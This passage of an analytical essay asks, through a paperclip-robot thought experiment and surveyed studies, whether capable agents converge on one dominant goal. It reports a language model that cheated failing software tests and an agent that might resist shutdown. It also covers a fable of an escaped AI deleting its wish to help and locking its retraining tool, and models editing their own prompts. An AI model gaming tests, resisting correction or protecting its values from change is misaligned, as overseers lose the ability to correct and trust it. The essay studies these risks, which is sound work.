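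Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, all from 2025. The tasks included science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety. They usually sampled at least 30 answers to each question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also held when the researchers compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. The longer and shorter answers were about equally accurate.

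As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, although the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to that point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, meaning that they improved more at identifying the target than at pursuing it consistently.

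This seems to contradict Ajayi and colleagues, who found that reasoning made models more consistent. But they compared models with reasoning switched on and off, while Hägele and colleagues mainly compared answers that happened to be long or short. When Hägele and colleagues allowed the models more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for all except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it further, but a robot that has already bent the wire can't average that attempt with another.

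The results are a good reason to doubt that a capable model's failures would all serve one hidden goal. They don't show that the model lacks a goal, because a robot whose only goal was to make paperclips could still fail in a different way each time if the work was hard. A consistent error doesn't show that an agent has a goal either. The robot that always stops to the left of the bench has an error-incoherence of 0, but the cause could be a worn wheel. Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks with clear right answers, where they thought the training objective matched what people wanted. They warn that when the two don't match, the mismatch could account for most of the error as models improve.

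*Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* can both be right because they study different kinds of consistency. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues compared a model's choices between many outcomes, none of which was the correct answer, and tested whether one ranking could explain them. Their method averages over repeated answers and treats the remaining variation as part of each outcome's utility. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues studied that kind of variation in repeated attempts at a single task. A model could rank every outcome consistently and still be unreliable at bringing about the one it ranked highest, or it could make the same mistake every time on each task while preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

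### A devaluation test for robots

None of these studies followed a trained agent with a body as it became more capable. Engineers could do that by adapting Adams and Dickinson's test. They could train robots with small, medium and large networks to make paperclips in several factories, until each robot had routines such as fetching wire and docking. Then, away from the shelves, they could tell a robot that the wire on the left-hand shelf now snaps when bent. If the goal of making paperclips governs the routine, the robot should stop fetching that wire without trying it first. If it keeps going to the shelf, the routine has become a habit.

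The engineers would need to do this for every routine they could identify, in both familiar and new factories, and repeat each test perhaps 50 times. If the larger robots nearly always dropped a routine once it stopped producing paperclips, that would be strong evidence that learning can leave an agent with one dominant goal. If they kept some routines in certain rooms and dropped them in others, that would favour shard theory. If their failures had nothing in common from one attempt to the next, that would show that the robots were bad at the job, and the engineers would have to give them easier work before they could tell how many goals the robots had.

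## Does feedback from the environment restrain a goal or strengthen it?

When the paperclip robot drifts left, its camera shows the bench sliding out of view, and the robot steers right. The environment has corrected the robot, as described in the third step of the embodiment objection, but the correction only gets it back to making paperclips. Feedback can stop one goal from dominating only if it makes the robot stop or do something else once it has enough paperclips.

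### Keeping a quantity within limits

Steering back towards the bench is negative feedback, in which a system measures how far it is from a target and acts to reduce that distance. Positive feedback makes a difference grow, as when a microphone picks up sound from the loudspeaker it feeds and the howl gets louder.

Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and early cyberneticist, based a theory of adaptive behaviour on negative feedback. He used the term "essential variables" for quantities, such as body temperature and blood sugar, that an organism must keep within limits to survive. In his theory, an organism normally reacts to its surroundings in a settled way. If an essential variable leaves its limits, a second feedback loop keeps changing how the organism reacts until the variable returns. In the 1940s Ashby built the homeostat, a machine of four linked units. It switched between random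 settings until it reached a stable one.

The paperclip robot could treat its battery charge as an essential variable. If the charge kept falling below 10 per cent, the second loop would try new docking rules until one worked. This fits the embodiment objection well, because an organism has several essential variables and any of them can interrupt what it is doing. But the loop changes only the robot's behaviour, not the limits. If engineers made the number of paperclips an essential variable with a lower limit and no upper one, the same loop would push the robot to make more whenever it had too few, but would never make it stop.

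### Reward as the reduction of a deficit

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combined this idea with learning from reward. They define an animal's "drive" as the distance between its internal state and its targets:

D = (Σ |*t*<sub>i</sub> − *h*<sub>i</sub>|<sup>n</sup>)<sup>1/m</sup>

Here *h*<sub>i</sub> is the current level of a quantity such as blood sugar, *t*<sub>i</sub> is its target, and *n* and *m* set how steeply the drive rises. The reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it, so food is rewarding because it reduces a deficit.

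With *n* = 2 and *m* = 1, the drive is the sum of the squared deficits. Suppose the paperclip robot has a target of 100 paperclips and another for its battery charge:

| Change | Penalty before | Penalty after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91st paperclip | 100 | 81 | 19 |
| 100th paperclip | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 101st paperclip | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Battery rises from 40 points below target to 39 | 1,600 | 1,521 | 79 |

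A linear maximiser, whose utility is the number of paperclips, values all three paperclips equally and values charge only as a means of making more paperclips. The robot with squared deficits prefers a point of charge to the 91st paperclip and has a reason not to make the 101st.

Which need prevails depends on the size of each deficit. Removing one unit from a deficit of *d* earns 2*d* − 1, so the first paperclip earns 199 and beats the point of charge. Neither goal dominates, but this depends on the numbers the engineers choose. If they multiply the paperclip penalty by 100, even the hundredth paperclip earns 100, and paperclips beat the battery all the way to the target. If they set the target at a million paperclips, a robot that makes 192 a day will take more than 14 years to reach it and will have no reason to stop until then.

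Keramati and Gutkin choose *n* and *m* so that one need can also reduce the value of satisfying another. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the 91st paperclip brings a reward of 19 when the battery is at its target. When the battery is 40 points low, the same paperclip brings only about 1, while the next point of charge brings about 79. This is close to Heylighen's description, in which the most urgent need takes priority over the others until the situation changes.

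They also prove that an agent that maximises this reward will keep its internal state as close to its targets as possible, provided that it discounts later rewards. Suppose a robot's battery is 10 points below target, which gives a drive of 100. One plan reduces the deficit to 5 and then 0, for rewards of 75 and 25. Another lets the deficit rise to 30 before removing it, for rewards of −800 and 900. Both plans total 100, so without discounting the robot would have no reason to prefer either. If the second reward counts for only 0.9 as much as the first, the totals are 97.5 and 10, and the robot chooses the first, safer plan.

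A homeostatic agent can also act before a deficit appears. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, researchers repeatedly gave animals a distinctive signal and then injected them with alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the animals received the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because their bodies had already compensated. A simulated agent that learned from reductions in drive behaved similarly. Feedback had changed the animals' responses without changing the temperature they were defending.

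Researchers have since extended the theory. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies it to the appetite for salt, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* combines it with deep learning to model eating over longer periods. Both papers model how animals meet bodily needs, so they are stronger evidence that organisms have bounded goals than that robots will.

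### How a bounded goal can still lead to excess

An upper limit restrains an agent only if the agent can tell when it has reached that limit. If the robot's paperclip counter sticks at 90, the robot will expect a reward of 19 for every new paperclip and keep making them as steadily as a maximiser would. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that something like this happens when people overeat. The brain estimates from taste how much a food will reduce a deficit, and very tasty food can make the estimate too high.

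Squared penalties also give an agent a strong reason to protect what it has. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody will take all of the robot's 100 paperclips. Losing them would add a penalty of 10,000, so the expected penalty is 100. A lock that removed the risk would be worth as much to the robot as its last ten paperclips. The same lock would be worth one paperclip to a linear maximiser. A homeostatic robot is therefore less greedy but can be more protective, rather like Bostrom's agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips.

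### From self-maintenance to care for others

Christov-Moore and colleagues think that bodily needs can both set limits and lead an agent to care about others. A mortal agent's "integrity" is its ability to avoid states it cannot recover from, and its "health" is the likelihood that it will keep avoiding them over some period. Because bodies wear out and some damage is irreversible, an agent that does nothing tends to drift towards a state it cannot recover from.

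From this they derive care in several steps:

1. An agent that must counteract this drift needs a homeostatic drive to maintain itself.
2. If it looks far ahead, it can't foresee every danger, so it should keep many options open. They call this capacity "empowerment", and define it as the influence of the agent's actions on future states together with how accurately it can predict their effects.
3. Other agents can open up options or close them off, so it has a reason to keep helpful ones in good condition.
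4. The agent is part of the world it models and controls itself only imperfectly, so it has no fixed boundary. It may come to treat others that reliably coordinate with it as part of itself.

The second step turns a bounded need, such as charging a battery, into one with no obvious upper limit, because an agent can nearly always have more influence over the future. In a simple world without chance, researchers can measure empowerment by counting the different outcomes an agent can bring about. Suppose the paperclip robot can reach four rooms alone and eight if a technician unlocks some doors. It could reach the same eight by stealing the technician's key, so counting rooms would give the same result for cooperation and theft.

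Christov-Moore and colleagues would reply that the robot needs the technician for more than the key, and that restricting others often backfires over long periods. This is plausible for a robot that depends on people for repairs. But they limit the argument to "sufficiently interdependent" settings, so it weakens as the agent becomes more powerful, as does Cruz's argument from the need for cooperation.

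They report no experiments of their own but cite simulations by other researchers. In one line of work, agents that tried to keep the widest possible variety of future actions and states went straight to food when their energy was low and explored more freely at other times. This is decent evidence that a need can interrupt other behaviour without a separate reward for survival. When such an agent's representation of the world included the states of a simulated pet, the agent also gave up some of its own freedom of movement to let the pet move about more.

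In another experiment, which bears more directly on care, two agents each had to maintain homeostasis to survive. Agents helped their partner only when their own drive included the partner's deficit; being able to see the partner's condition was not enough. In the robot's case, giving a point of charge to another robot whose battery is 40 points low earns 79 if that deficit counts in the first robot's own penalty. Otherwise, it earns nothing and uses up the first robot's charge.

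This result is a problem for the derivation of care, because having a vulnerable body and seeing another's need were not enough to make the agents help. They helped once the researchers changed what counted as a deficit. A longer simulation, in which the agents had more to gain from each other's survival, might still produce care as a means of self-preservation, but that care would last only as long as the partner was useful.

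Christov-Moore and colleagues also expect mortal agents to be cautious about irreversible actions, which would be a useful restraint on a powerful machine. But being switched off for good is also irreversible, and they admit that an agent motivated to persist might resist it. They think a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous than one motivated to persist. They may be right, but the simulations they cite don't compare the two kinds of agent.

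### When feedback makes a goal stronger

Feedback can also make an agent pursue one thing more intensely. Suppose a counter above the robot's bench gives the robot a reward whenever a paperclip passes underneath. The robot accidentally passes the same paperclip under the counter twice and gets a second reward in a few seconds instead of 6 minutes. If the robot learns from reward, it will do this more often, and each success will reinforce the habit. This is reward hacking, and it makes the count govern the robot's behaviour more completely than before.

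Even feedback that correctly reports a failure can strengthen a goal. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta cite research at Anthropic in which a language model repeatedly failed software tests and then devised a way to cheat. The failures were accurate evidence that the model's work was not good enough, but it could respond to them either by improving the work or by defeating the tests.

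Selection can strengthen a goal across many machines. In a factory with 100 robots, for example, 90 might stop after making 100 paperclips a day while 10 carry on to 192. In each round, the owner replaces them all with 100 new robots, copying each type in proportion to its output. The unrestrained type grows from 10 per cent of the robots to about 60 per cent after four rounds and 95 per cent after eight. Market feedback to the owner has removed the restraint. If surplus paperclips cost the owner money, the same process could favour the robots that stop.

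Third, success can remove the limits that held the agent back. If the factory has only enough wire for 150 paperclips a day, the robot can't make more than that, however fast it works. If the robot can sell paperclips and order more wire, this limit disappears. If it can also buy machines, and its output grows by 10 per cent a month, it will be making nearly ten times as many paperclips after two years.

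Such limits restrict what a maximiser achieves without weakening its goal. When the wire runs out, a linear maximiser has a reason to look for more, perhaps in the walls, but a robot whose goal was only 100 paperclips has no such reason if it has already made them. The same feedback can therefore affect two agents differently, depending on their goals.

There is some evidence that giving language models more control can make things worse. Pihlakas and colleagues cite *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, in which Seungpil Lee and colleagues had models play slot machines. When the models could choose their own targets and bet sizes, they went bankrupt substantially more often and behaved less rationally. This may be partly because a player who can make larger bets can lose everything sooner. But even clear feedback, in the form of losses, didn't reliably make the models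 stop.

### Language models and potatoes

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can pursue bounded or balanced goals. They ran two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, 10 times each on every test, with 100 steps per run. The models had no bodies. At each step they read a few numbers, chose how much to consume or harvest, and received a written report of their reward.

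In the simplest homeostatic test, each model ate potatoes to keep one internal quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up or down. Both models mostly succeeded. A harder version had two independent quantities, and both models often pushed one far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini began to overconsume occasionally at the eighth step. From the thirty-first step, it mostly added 5 to its previous amount, choosing 15, then 20, then 25, until it was consuming 325 at a time. One quantity finished 10,978 above its target of 100. In another run, the model stayed close to both targets for about 40 steps, then drifted upwards and ended 227 above one of them.

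In these failures, the model kept moving away from its target despite accurate negative feedback at every step. This is not reward hacking in the usual sense, because the reported reward got worse as the model moved away.

In the run that ended with one quantity 10,978 above target, the model was still regulating the other. At the last step, that second quantity was 6 below its target, and the model correctly added 6. Because resources were unlimited and the two needs didn't compete, this run can't show which need would have prevailed in a conflict.

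Another test did create a conflict, because the models could collect at most 10 units per step, divided between two resources. Each further unit of a resource earned less than the one before, so the best strategy was to keep the totals roughly equal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with a fairly even split, but from the eleventh step it put all 10 units into the first resource. It finished with 1,076 of the first and 154 of the second, when it could have had 615 of each. Adding a sentence about the benefit of balance to the instructions helped considerably but didn't prevent every failure. In one run with this hint, GPT-4o mini still put everything into one resource from the sixth step onwards.

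The models were more moderate when overconsumption reduced the supply. In a test where potatoes regrew more slowly if fewer remained, Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to harvest too many but didn't use them all up, and GPT-4o mini tended to harvest too few. These results are consistent with the idea that limited resources restrain an agent, but the tests differed in too many other ways to establish it.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose publish no overall failure rates. They describe the failures as frequent in the harder tests, show selected runs, and make the full logs available. Pihlakas and colleagues explain that averages would hide the patterns, because the failures start at different times and involve different resources. That is a good reason to show individual runs, but they could still have counted how many runs failed. Even then, 10 runs would give only a rough estimate. If 3 failed, the true rate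 could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Both models date from 2024, so the rates for current models could be very different.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that models may fall back on maximising a single quantity when they are uncertain, perhaps because their training added different rewards together linearly. With linear rewards, 10 units of one resource are worth as much as 5 units each of two, so an agent loses nothing by neglecting one. This could explain the lopsided harvests, but not why a model would keep eating when more food makes its reward worse.

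They also suggest "self-imitation drift", in which a model predicts its next action from the pattern of its recent ones. This fits the runaway consumption better. A system trained to continue text might well follow 15, 20 and 25 with 30, whatever the numbers stand for. If so, positive feedback from the model's own record drove the increases, and the behaviour was closer to a habit than to a goal of maximising consumption.

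On either explanation, BioBlue is good evidence that feedback alone does not restrain an agent. It also shows that describing a bounded goal to a model doesn't ensure the model will act on it. A goal's form matters only if that goal guides the agent's choices. The case that form matters is fairly strong, since the arithmetic and the simulations of care both support it. The case that an agent's power over its surroundings matters more than feedback rests mainly on argument, with some support from the slot machines.

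### Separating the causes

Researchers could test these claims by training agents in a simulated paperclip factory and comparing groups that differ in only one condition. They could reward half the agents for every paperclip and the other half for reducing squared deficits in paperclips and battery charge. Within each group, half would have a fixed supply of wire, and half could exchange paperclips for more wire and machines. Half of each of these four groups would see accurate readings of their paperclips and charge at every step, and the rest only at every twentieth step. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) presents simulated grid worlds with homeostatic goals and several agents, which could be a starting point.

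That makes eight combinations, and running each one 50 times gives 400 runs. Some of BioBlue's failures began only after 40 steps or more, so each run should last much longer than 100 steps. The researchers would record how often an agent kept making paperclips when its own battery, or another agent's, was well below target. If frequent, accurate feedback is the main restraint, it should reduce this behaviour under both kinds of reward. If the form of the goal matters more, the agents with squared deficits should stop near their target even when they see the count less often. If power matters, the kind of reward should make the most difference among agents that can buy more wire.

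Language models need a separate test because they can imitate their own earlier actions. Pihlakas and Kuriakose note that the models didn't strictly need their message history to do the BioBlue tasks. Researchers could repeat the tests without it, showing a model only the instructions, the current numbers and its latest reward. If the runaway consumption disappeared, the model's record of its own actions was probably the cause. If it continued, it would be much harder to dismiss the suspicion that training had left the model with a tendency to maximise.

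## Would a capable agent remove the tendencies that compete with its goal?

Adams's rats couldn't look up the stored value of pressing a lever and correct it, and the Brelands' raccoon couldn't delete its urge to rub coins. A capable machine might be able to retrain its network, replace a worn wheel, or order a better machine to do the work. Defenders of the paperclip story can therefore reply that the number of tendencies an agent starts with matters little, because a capable agent will get rid of any that reduce the number of paperclips it makes.

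### When removing a habit pays

Suppose the paperclip robot has a habit of recounting its finished tray, which cuts its average output from 8 paperclips an hour to 6.4. It can retrain itself to drop the habit, but it has to stand idle for 10 hours while it does so. If the factory will close in T hours, the robot makes 6.4T paperclips with the habit and 8(T − 10) without it. Removal pays only if

8(T − 10) > 6.4T, which means T > 50

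With 40 hours left, a robot would make 240 paperclips if it retrained itself to remove the habit and 256 if it didn't. With 100 hours left, it would make 720 if it retrained itself and 640 if it didn't. A robot dominated by its paperclip goal should therefore keep the habit when it has 40 hours left and remove it when it has 100. Researchers can look for this difference, but a robot that keeps the habit during its last two days of work is not evidence against dominance.

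The gain can be too small to justify retraining, even over long periods. If a reflex reduces output by one paperclip a month, removing it would take 80 months to make up for the 80 paperclips lost during retraining. Retraining can also fail. If there is a 10 per cent chance that it will leave the recounting robot unable to make anything, removing the habit increases expected output only when more than 90 hours remain. At 20 per cent it never does, because the retrained robot's expected output is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 paperclips an hour, no better than before, and it has lost 10 hours of production.

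Machines can reduce these losses by trying a change on one copy first. In a factory with 100 identical robots, one could retrain itself for 10 hours while the others kept working, which would mean making 64 fewer paperclips. If the others could then copy the result instantly, the factory would make 160 more paperclips an hour and recover the loss in 24 minutes. If the attempt failed, the factory would lose one robot. No animal can do this, so raccoons and rats may be a poor guide to how long a bad habit would last in such a machine.

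Copying helps less with tendencies that come from hardware, because somebody has to replace the worn wheel on each robot. Replacing the wheel may also reveal a habit that the wear had been offsetting. If the robot has learned to steer slightly right to correct a drift to the left, it will drift right once the wheels match.

In the calculation so far, we assumed that the robot chooses changes to itself only by how many paperclips they would produce. An agent with several goals needs some other reason to reduce them to one, and the reason usually suggested is that it would otherwise lose things it values.

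### The money pump

Suppose the robot's preferences run in a circle, like those of Omohundro's traveller between Memphis, New York and Chicago. It prefers copper wire to steel, steel to brass, and brass to copper, and it starts with copper. A trader offers it brass for its copper and one paperclip, then steel for the brass and another paperclip, then copper for the steel and a third. The robot accepts each offer because it prefers the new wire enough to give up a paperclip for it. It ends with the copper it started with and three fewer paperclips, and the trader can repeat the process. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

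An agent with many tendencies could acquire preferences like these even if each tendency were consistent. Suppose the robot judges wire by three criteria. The first ranks copper highest, then steel, then brass. The second ranks steel highest, then brass, then copper, and the third ranks brass highest, then copper, then steel. If the robot compares two wires at a time and takes the one that ranks higher on at least two criteria, it prefers copper to steel, steel to brass and brass to copper. Company boards that decide by majority vote can also end up with circular preferences, and many do well anyway, presumably because few outsiders know the directors' preferences well enough to exploit them.

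The coherence argument generalises from the money pump. According to this argument, an agent is liable to end up worse off by its own standards unless it behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, and capable agents will avoid this, so they will behave like maximisers. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a fairly moderate version. She thinks such arguments show that there is a force pushing agents towards consistently doing whatever makes the outcomes they favour more likely, but she allows that an inconsistent agent may never face the situations in which it would lose out.

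Repairing an inconsistency also has a drawback. To break the cycle, the robot must give up one of its three preferences. If it gives up its preference for brass over copper, it will then pay to exchange brass for copper, the wire it currently considers worse.

### Agents that can't rank everything

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), argues that no theorem supports the first step of the coherence argument. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the most cited result, that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. This does not show that an agent which breaks an axiom will lose anything. Other results do involve such losses, but they either concern only the agent's beliefs or assume some of the axioms.

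Thornley concentrates on the axiom of completeness, under which an agent comparing any two options either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If the robot is indifferent between two identical spools of wire, adding a paperclip to either spool is enough to make the robot prefer it. But the robot might have no preference between a new wheel and a new battery, and still have none when somebody adds a paperclip to the battery. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. His own example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, where adding a dollar to the egg need not make someone prefer it.

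An agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid another money pump by following a policy Thornley proposes, which is never to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Suppose the robot has a battery and a paperclip, and has no preference between the pair and a wheel, or between the wheel and the battery alone. Its preferences allow it to trade the pair for the wheel and then the wheel for the battery, losing a paperclip for nothing, but they don't require it to make either trade. Under Thornley's policy, a robot that has given up the pair for the wheel refuses the battery alone and keeps the wheel.

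Thornley proves that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that those preferences don't run in circles and that the agent knows what offers are coming and can foresee its own choices. Although the policy doesn't help the robot that goes round and round between copper, steel and brass, it protects a robot that values both paperclips and its own safety and has never settled how many paperclips its safety is worth. Omohundro's argument seemed to give such a robot a reason to settle this, but that reason is much weaker if Thornley is right.

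The main dispute is over whether past offers should count. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who has defended money-pump arguments at length, assumes that the rationality of a choice depends only on the options still open to the agent. Thornley's policy breaks this rule, because the robot refuses the battery due to an offer that is no longer available. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that Thornley's argument strongly challenges the rule, and concludes that rationality does not require coherence. For predicting what machines will do, Thornley's position seems stronger, since a machine with something to lose has a good reason to remember what it turned down. The policy does depend on that memory, and a robot that erased its record of past offers every night could lose a paperclip every day.

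Incomplete preferences also complicate decisions under risk. According to *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), an agent with such preferences over a rich enough set of outcomes can't satisfy two plausible axioms together. One is independence, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms: if you prefer one option to another, you should still prefer it when both are mixed with the same chance of something else. The other says that you should prefer one gamble to another only if you prefer some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. The paper gives up independence. A critic who commented on Thornley's post raised a more practical objection, asking for a concrete case of a highly capable and useful system with incomplete preferences. That is a fair request, but the coherence argument also needs somebody to show that capable systems do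 lose out by having incomplete preferences.

### Which tendency does the editing?

A capable agent should remove habits more readily than competing goals. The robot's habit of recounting its tray doesn't depend on any estimate of what will happen, so it doesn't affect how the robot rates a plan to stop recounting. But if the robot also wants to stay cool, it will count future overheating against any plan to remove that goal. People seem to be similar. Many smokers would take a pill that ended their craving, but few parents would take one that ended their love for their children so that they could get more work done.

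*Clippy, the friendly paperclipper* is a short fable about this choice. In 2031 a company builds a factory AI by joining several existing systems, and trains it to like both making paperclips and helping people. The AI escapes and starts turning the moon into paperclips, but leaves the earth alone. Then it works out how to retrain its critic, the network that estimates how good each plan is, and considers deleting its wish to help people. The plan scores slightly better for paperclips and much worse for helping. The fable doesn't say what the AI does, because that depends on how it was trained and how it combines the two estimates.

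Suppose, using invented numbers, that keeping both values scores 100 for paperclips and 50 for helping, while deleting the wish to help scores 110 and 0. An agent that adds the two scores keeps both values, by 150 to 110. An agent that judges each plan by its lower score also keeps both, by 50 to 0. But shard theory says that the strength of a value depends on the situation. Suppose that at its workbench the agent counts paperclips five times as heavily and helping only half as much. The weighted scores then add up to 525 for keeping both values and 550 for deletion, so an agent that considers the plan at its workbench will delete its wish to help.

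Deleting a value also has an advantage over keeping both, because the agent may need to choose deletion only once. Afterwards it no longer has the value that would make it want to reverse the change. But the agent could protect that value first. While away from its bench, it might foresee what it would do there and lock up the retraining tool. So an agent guided by different values at different times could end up with one dominant goal or with permanent protection for several, depending partly on where it was when it first learned to edit itself.

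A reader of the fable objected, much as Bostrom and Häggström might, that an agent which predicted the results correctly would never change its values. That is true of an agent with one fixed standard, but the agent at its bench uses a different standard from the one it uses elsewhere. Another reader pointed out that the fable assumes an AI that cares about people, which is the hard part to achieve, and the fable's author agreed. But the question of dominance doesn't depend on what the second value is, and a wish to stay cool might be much easier to instil.

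### Would it build a successor with one goal?

An agent that keeps its own values might still build a machine with a single fixed goal. In *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022), the blogger nostalgebraist calls an agent a "wrapper-mind" if it uses all its intelligence to serve a fixed goal that nothing it learns can change. In the discussion, Vladimir Nesov agreed that human values are not a fixed goal of this kind. But he expected AIs without fixed goals to build wrapper-minds or become them, because he thought wrapper-minds are best at achieving goals. He called it "not impossible, merely impossibly sad" to never build one and so fail to use the universe as efficiently as possible.

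This would be a loss only for an agent that always wanted more. A robot that wants 100 paperclips and a charged battery loses nothing by leaving the rest of the universe alone, though it might build machines to guard what it has. Alexander Turner, who co-proposed shard theory, also asked why anyone should expect trained agents to develop a single goal that is active in every situation, since as far as he knew nobody had observed such a goal. The CoinRun agents that kept running to the right come fairly close, but only within one video game.

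Quintin Pope had no objection to maximising expected utility as such. He thought that for human beings it would look like a negotiated settlement among all their values rather than a collapse into one narrow aim. A robot could likewise settle on a point of battery charge being worth three paperclips, and hand this exchange rate to a successor that could never revise it. The successor would be a wrapper-mind, but neither paperclips nor charge would dominate its behaviour.

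An agent might even modify itself to add values, such as the taste for revenge and the commitment to promises that Omohundro and Bostrom mentioned. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest that an advanced AI could also change its utility function to cooperate, bargain or resist blackmail, but this works only if other agents can at least partly see that function. Miller et al. think that AIs in very competitive surroundings might end up with nearly the same utility function, designed for its effect on the others. For example, a paperclip machine and a staple machine that shared a wire supply could each come to value the other's products, because neither would otherwise trust the other near the wire. If the change was genuine and permanent, the goal of making paperclips would have less control over the paperclip machine, even though the machine made the change to serve that goal.

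### Repairing a mind from inside

Even an agent that wants to remove everything that competes with its goal has to do so with the mind it already has. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the difficulty with two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game. He is outside the game, can hold all of it in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy acts in the real world. She is smaller than the world she is trying to predict, so she can't model all of it, and she is made of parts that can change and work against one another.

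Most theories of ideal agents describe an agent like Alexei. One such agent is AIXI, the decision-maker Armstrong used as his example of an agent that nobody could build. The paperclip robot is in Emmy's position, which affects its attempts to improve itself in several ways.

An agent's knowledge of its own habits can mislead it. *Embedded Agency* imagines an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, which would cause plenty of other problems. The agent concludes that going right leads to disaster, so it keeps going left. The paperclip robot could reason this way about its habit of docking every 4 hours. It might expect to work for 8 hours without docking only if its battery sensor had failed, in which case it would probably end up stranded in a corridor. This reasoning would lead it to keep the habit. One remedy is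 for the robot to try every action occasionally, whatever it expects, although some actions are too dangerous to try.

If the robot designs a more intelligent successor, it may also have to trust a mind that it can't fully check. It has to make sure in advance that the successor will use its intelligence for paperclips, but it can't follow all of the successor's reasoning, and there are mathematical obstacles to proving that a more powerful reasoner is reliable. The successor would also have to work out what a less intelligent machine with a cruder picture of the world had meant by "paperclip".

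Finally, the robot can create new competitors while trying to work more efficiently. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent that wants to save the world and sets up a sub-agent to make money. The sub-agent may suggest plans that seem only to make money but would destroy the world to make more. The paperclip robot might train a purchasing program, reward it for every metre of wire it obtains, and later find that it has bought enough wire to block the aisles. The robot can create such a competitor by accident, because a search through enough possible programs may find one that pursues its own aim.

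*Embedded Agency* surveys problems its authors had not solved, but it doesn't prove them unsolvable. Even without guaranteed solutions, the robot's paperclip goal could still dominate, prevailing in nearly every conflict, if its repairs usually worked and it caught most of its mistakes. The problems are most serious for Bostrom's machine, which is supposed to keep one goal through a very long series of improvements. If each redesign had a 1 per cent chance of corrupting the goal and nothing corrected the damage, the goal would have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 redesigns.

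### Models that rewrote their own instructions

Researchers have already observed AI models editing part of what guides them. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. Each model started with a blank prompt. It wrote a draft, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopted it, rejected it or declared that it had finished. Most runs allowed up to 20 revisions.

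Stroganov ran each model three times under each of three instructions, for a total of 54 runs. In "freedom" mode the models had no assigned goal, in "happiness" mode they were to make themselves happier, and in "improvement" mode they were to make themselves better in whatever sense they chose. The models declared that they had finished in 15 of the 18 freedom runs, 9 of the happiness runs and 7 of the improvement runs, but the differences between models were larger than those between modes.

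Stroganov also tested whether the changes made in improvement mode had made any difference. For a sample of revisions, he generated answers to the same question under the old prompt and the new one. The model, using the old prompt, judged which answer was better without being told which prompt had produced each one. He counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when the answers appeared in the opposite order.

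| Model | Runs it declared finished | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

In one run Stroganov let GPT-4o continue past the limit, and it was still revising its prompt after 101 versions. This is a little like Bostrom's agent that never stops checking its 32 paperclips, except that the agent becomes slightly more certain with each check. GPT-4o mostly replaced one adjective with another, and its own judgements showed no improvement. A model that can't tell whether a change has helped will struggle to remove whatever hinders its goal. None of the models allowed for the chance that a single test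 conversation had gone well by luck.

Every model included honesty, clarity and curiosity among its values in most of its runs, and none adopted deception or the pursuit of power. But the wording changed a lot. In 22 of the 54 runs, a prompt dropped words about honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty that an earlier version had contained. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values directly, without any prompt editing. Each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than the other models' answers, which suggests that tendencies from training largely determined what the models wrote.

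The sample is small, with three runs for each combination of model and mode, and the models judged their own work. The two Claude models did best in the comparison, and Stroganov discloses that Claude helped write the paper. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be better at noticing when a change achieved nothing.

Rewriting a prompt is most like changing a goal in robots such as those Sharrock and colleagues describe, where the assigned goal is a line of text that a language model reads. Such a robot could replace "make paperclips" with "make staples" in a moment, without standing idle for 10 hours. But this would not change the network's trained tendencies, including any that compete with making paperclips. In Stroganov's study, such tendencies seem to have shaped how the models edited their prompts, and the models had no tool for changing them. He measured mainly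 what the prompts contained, so a value could disappear from the text and still guide the model's behaviour.

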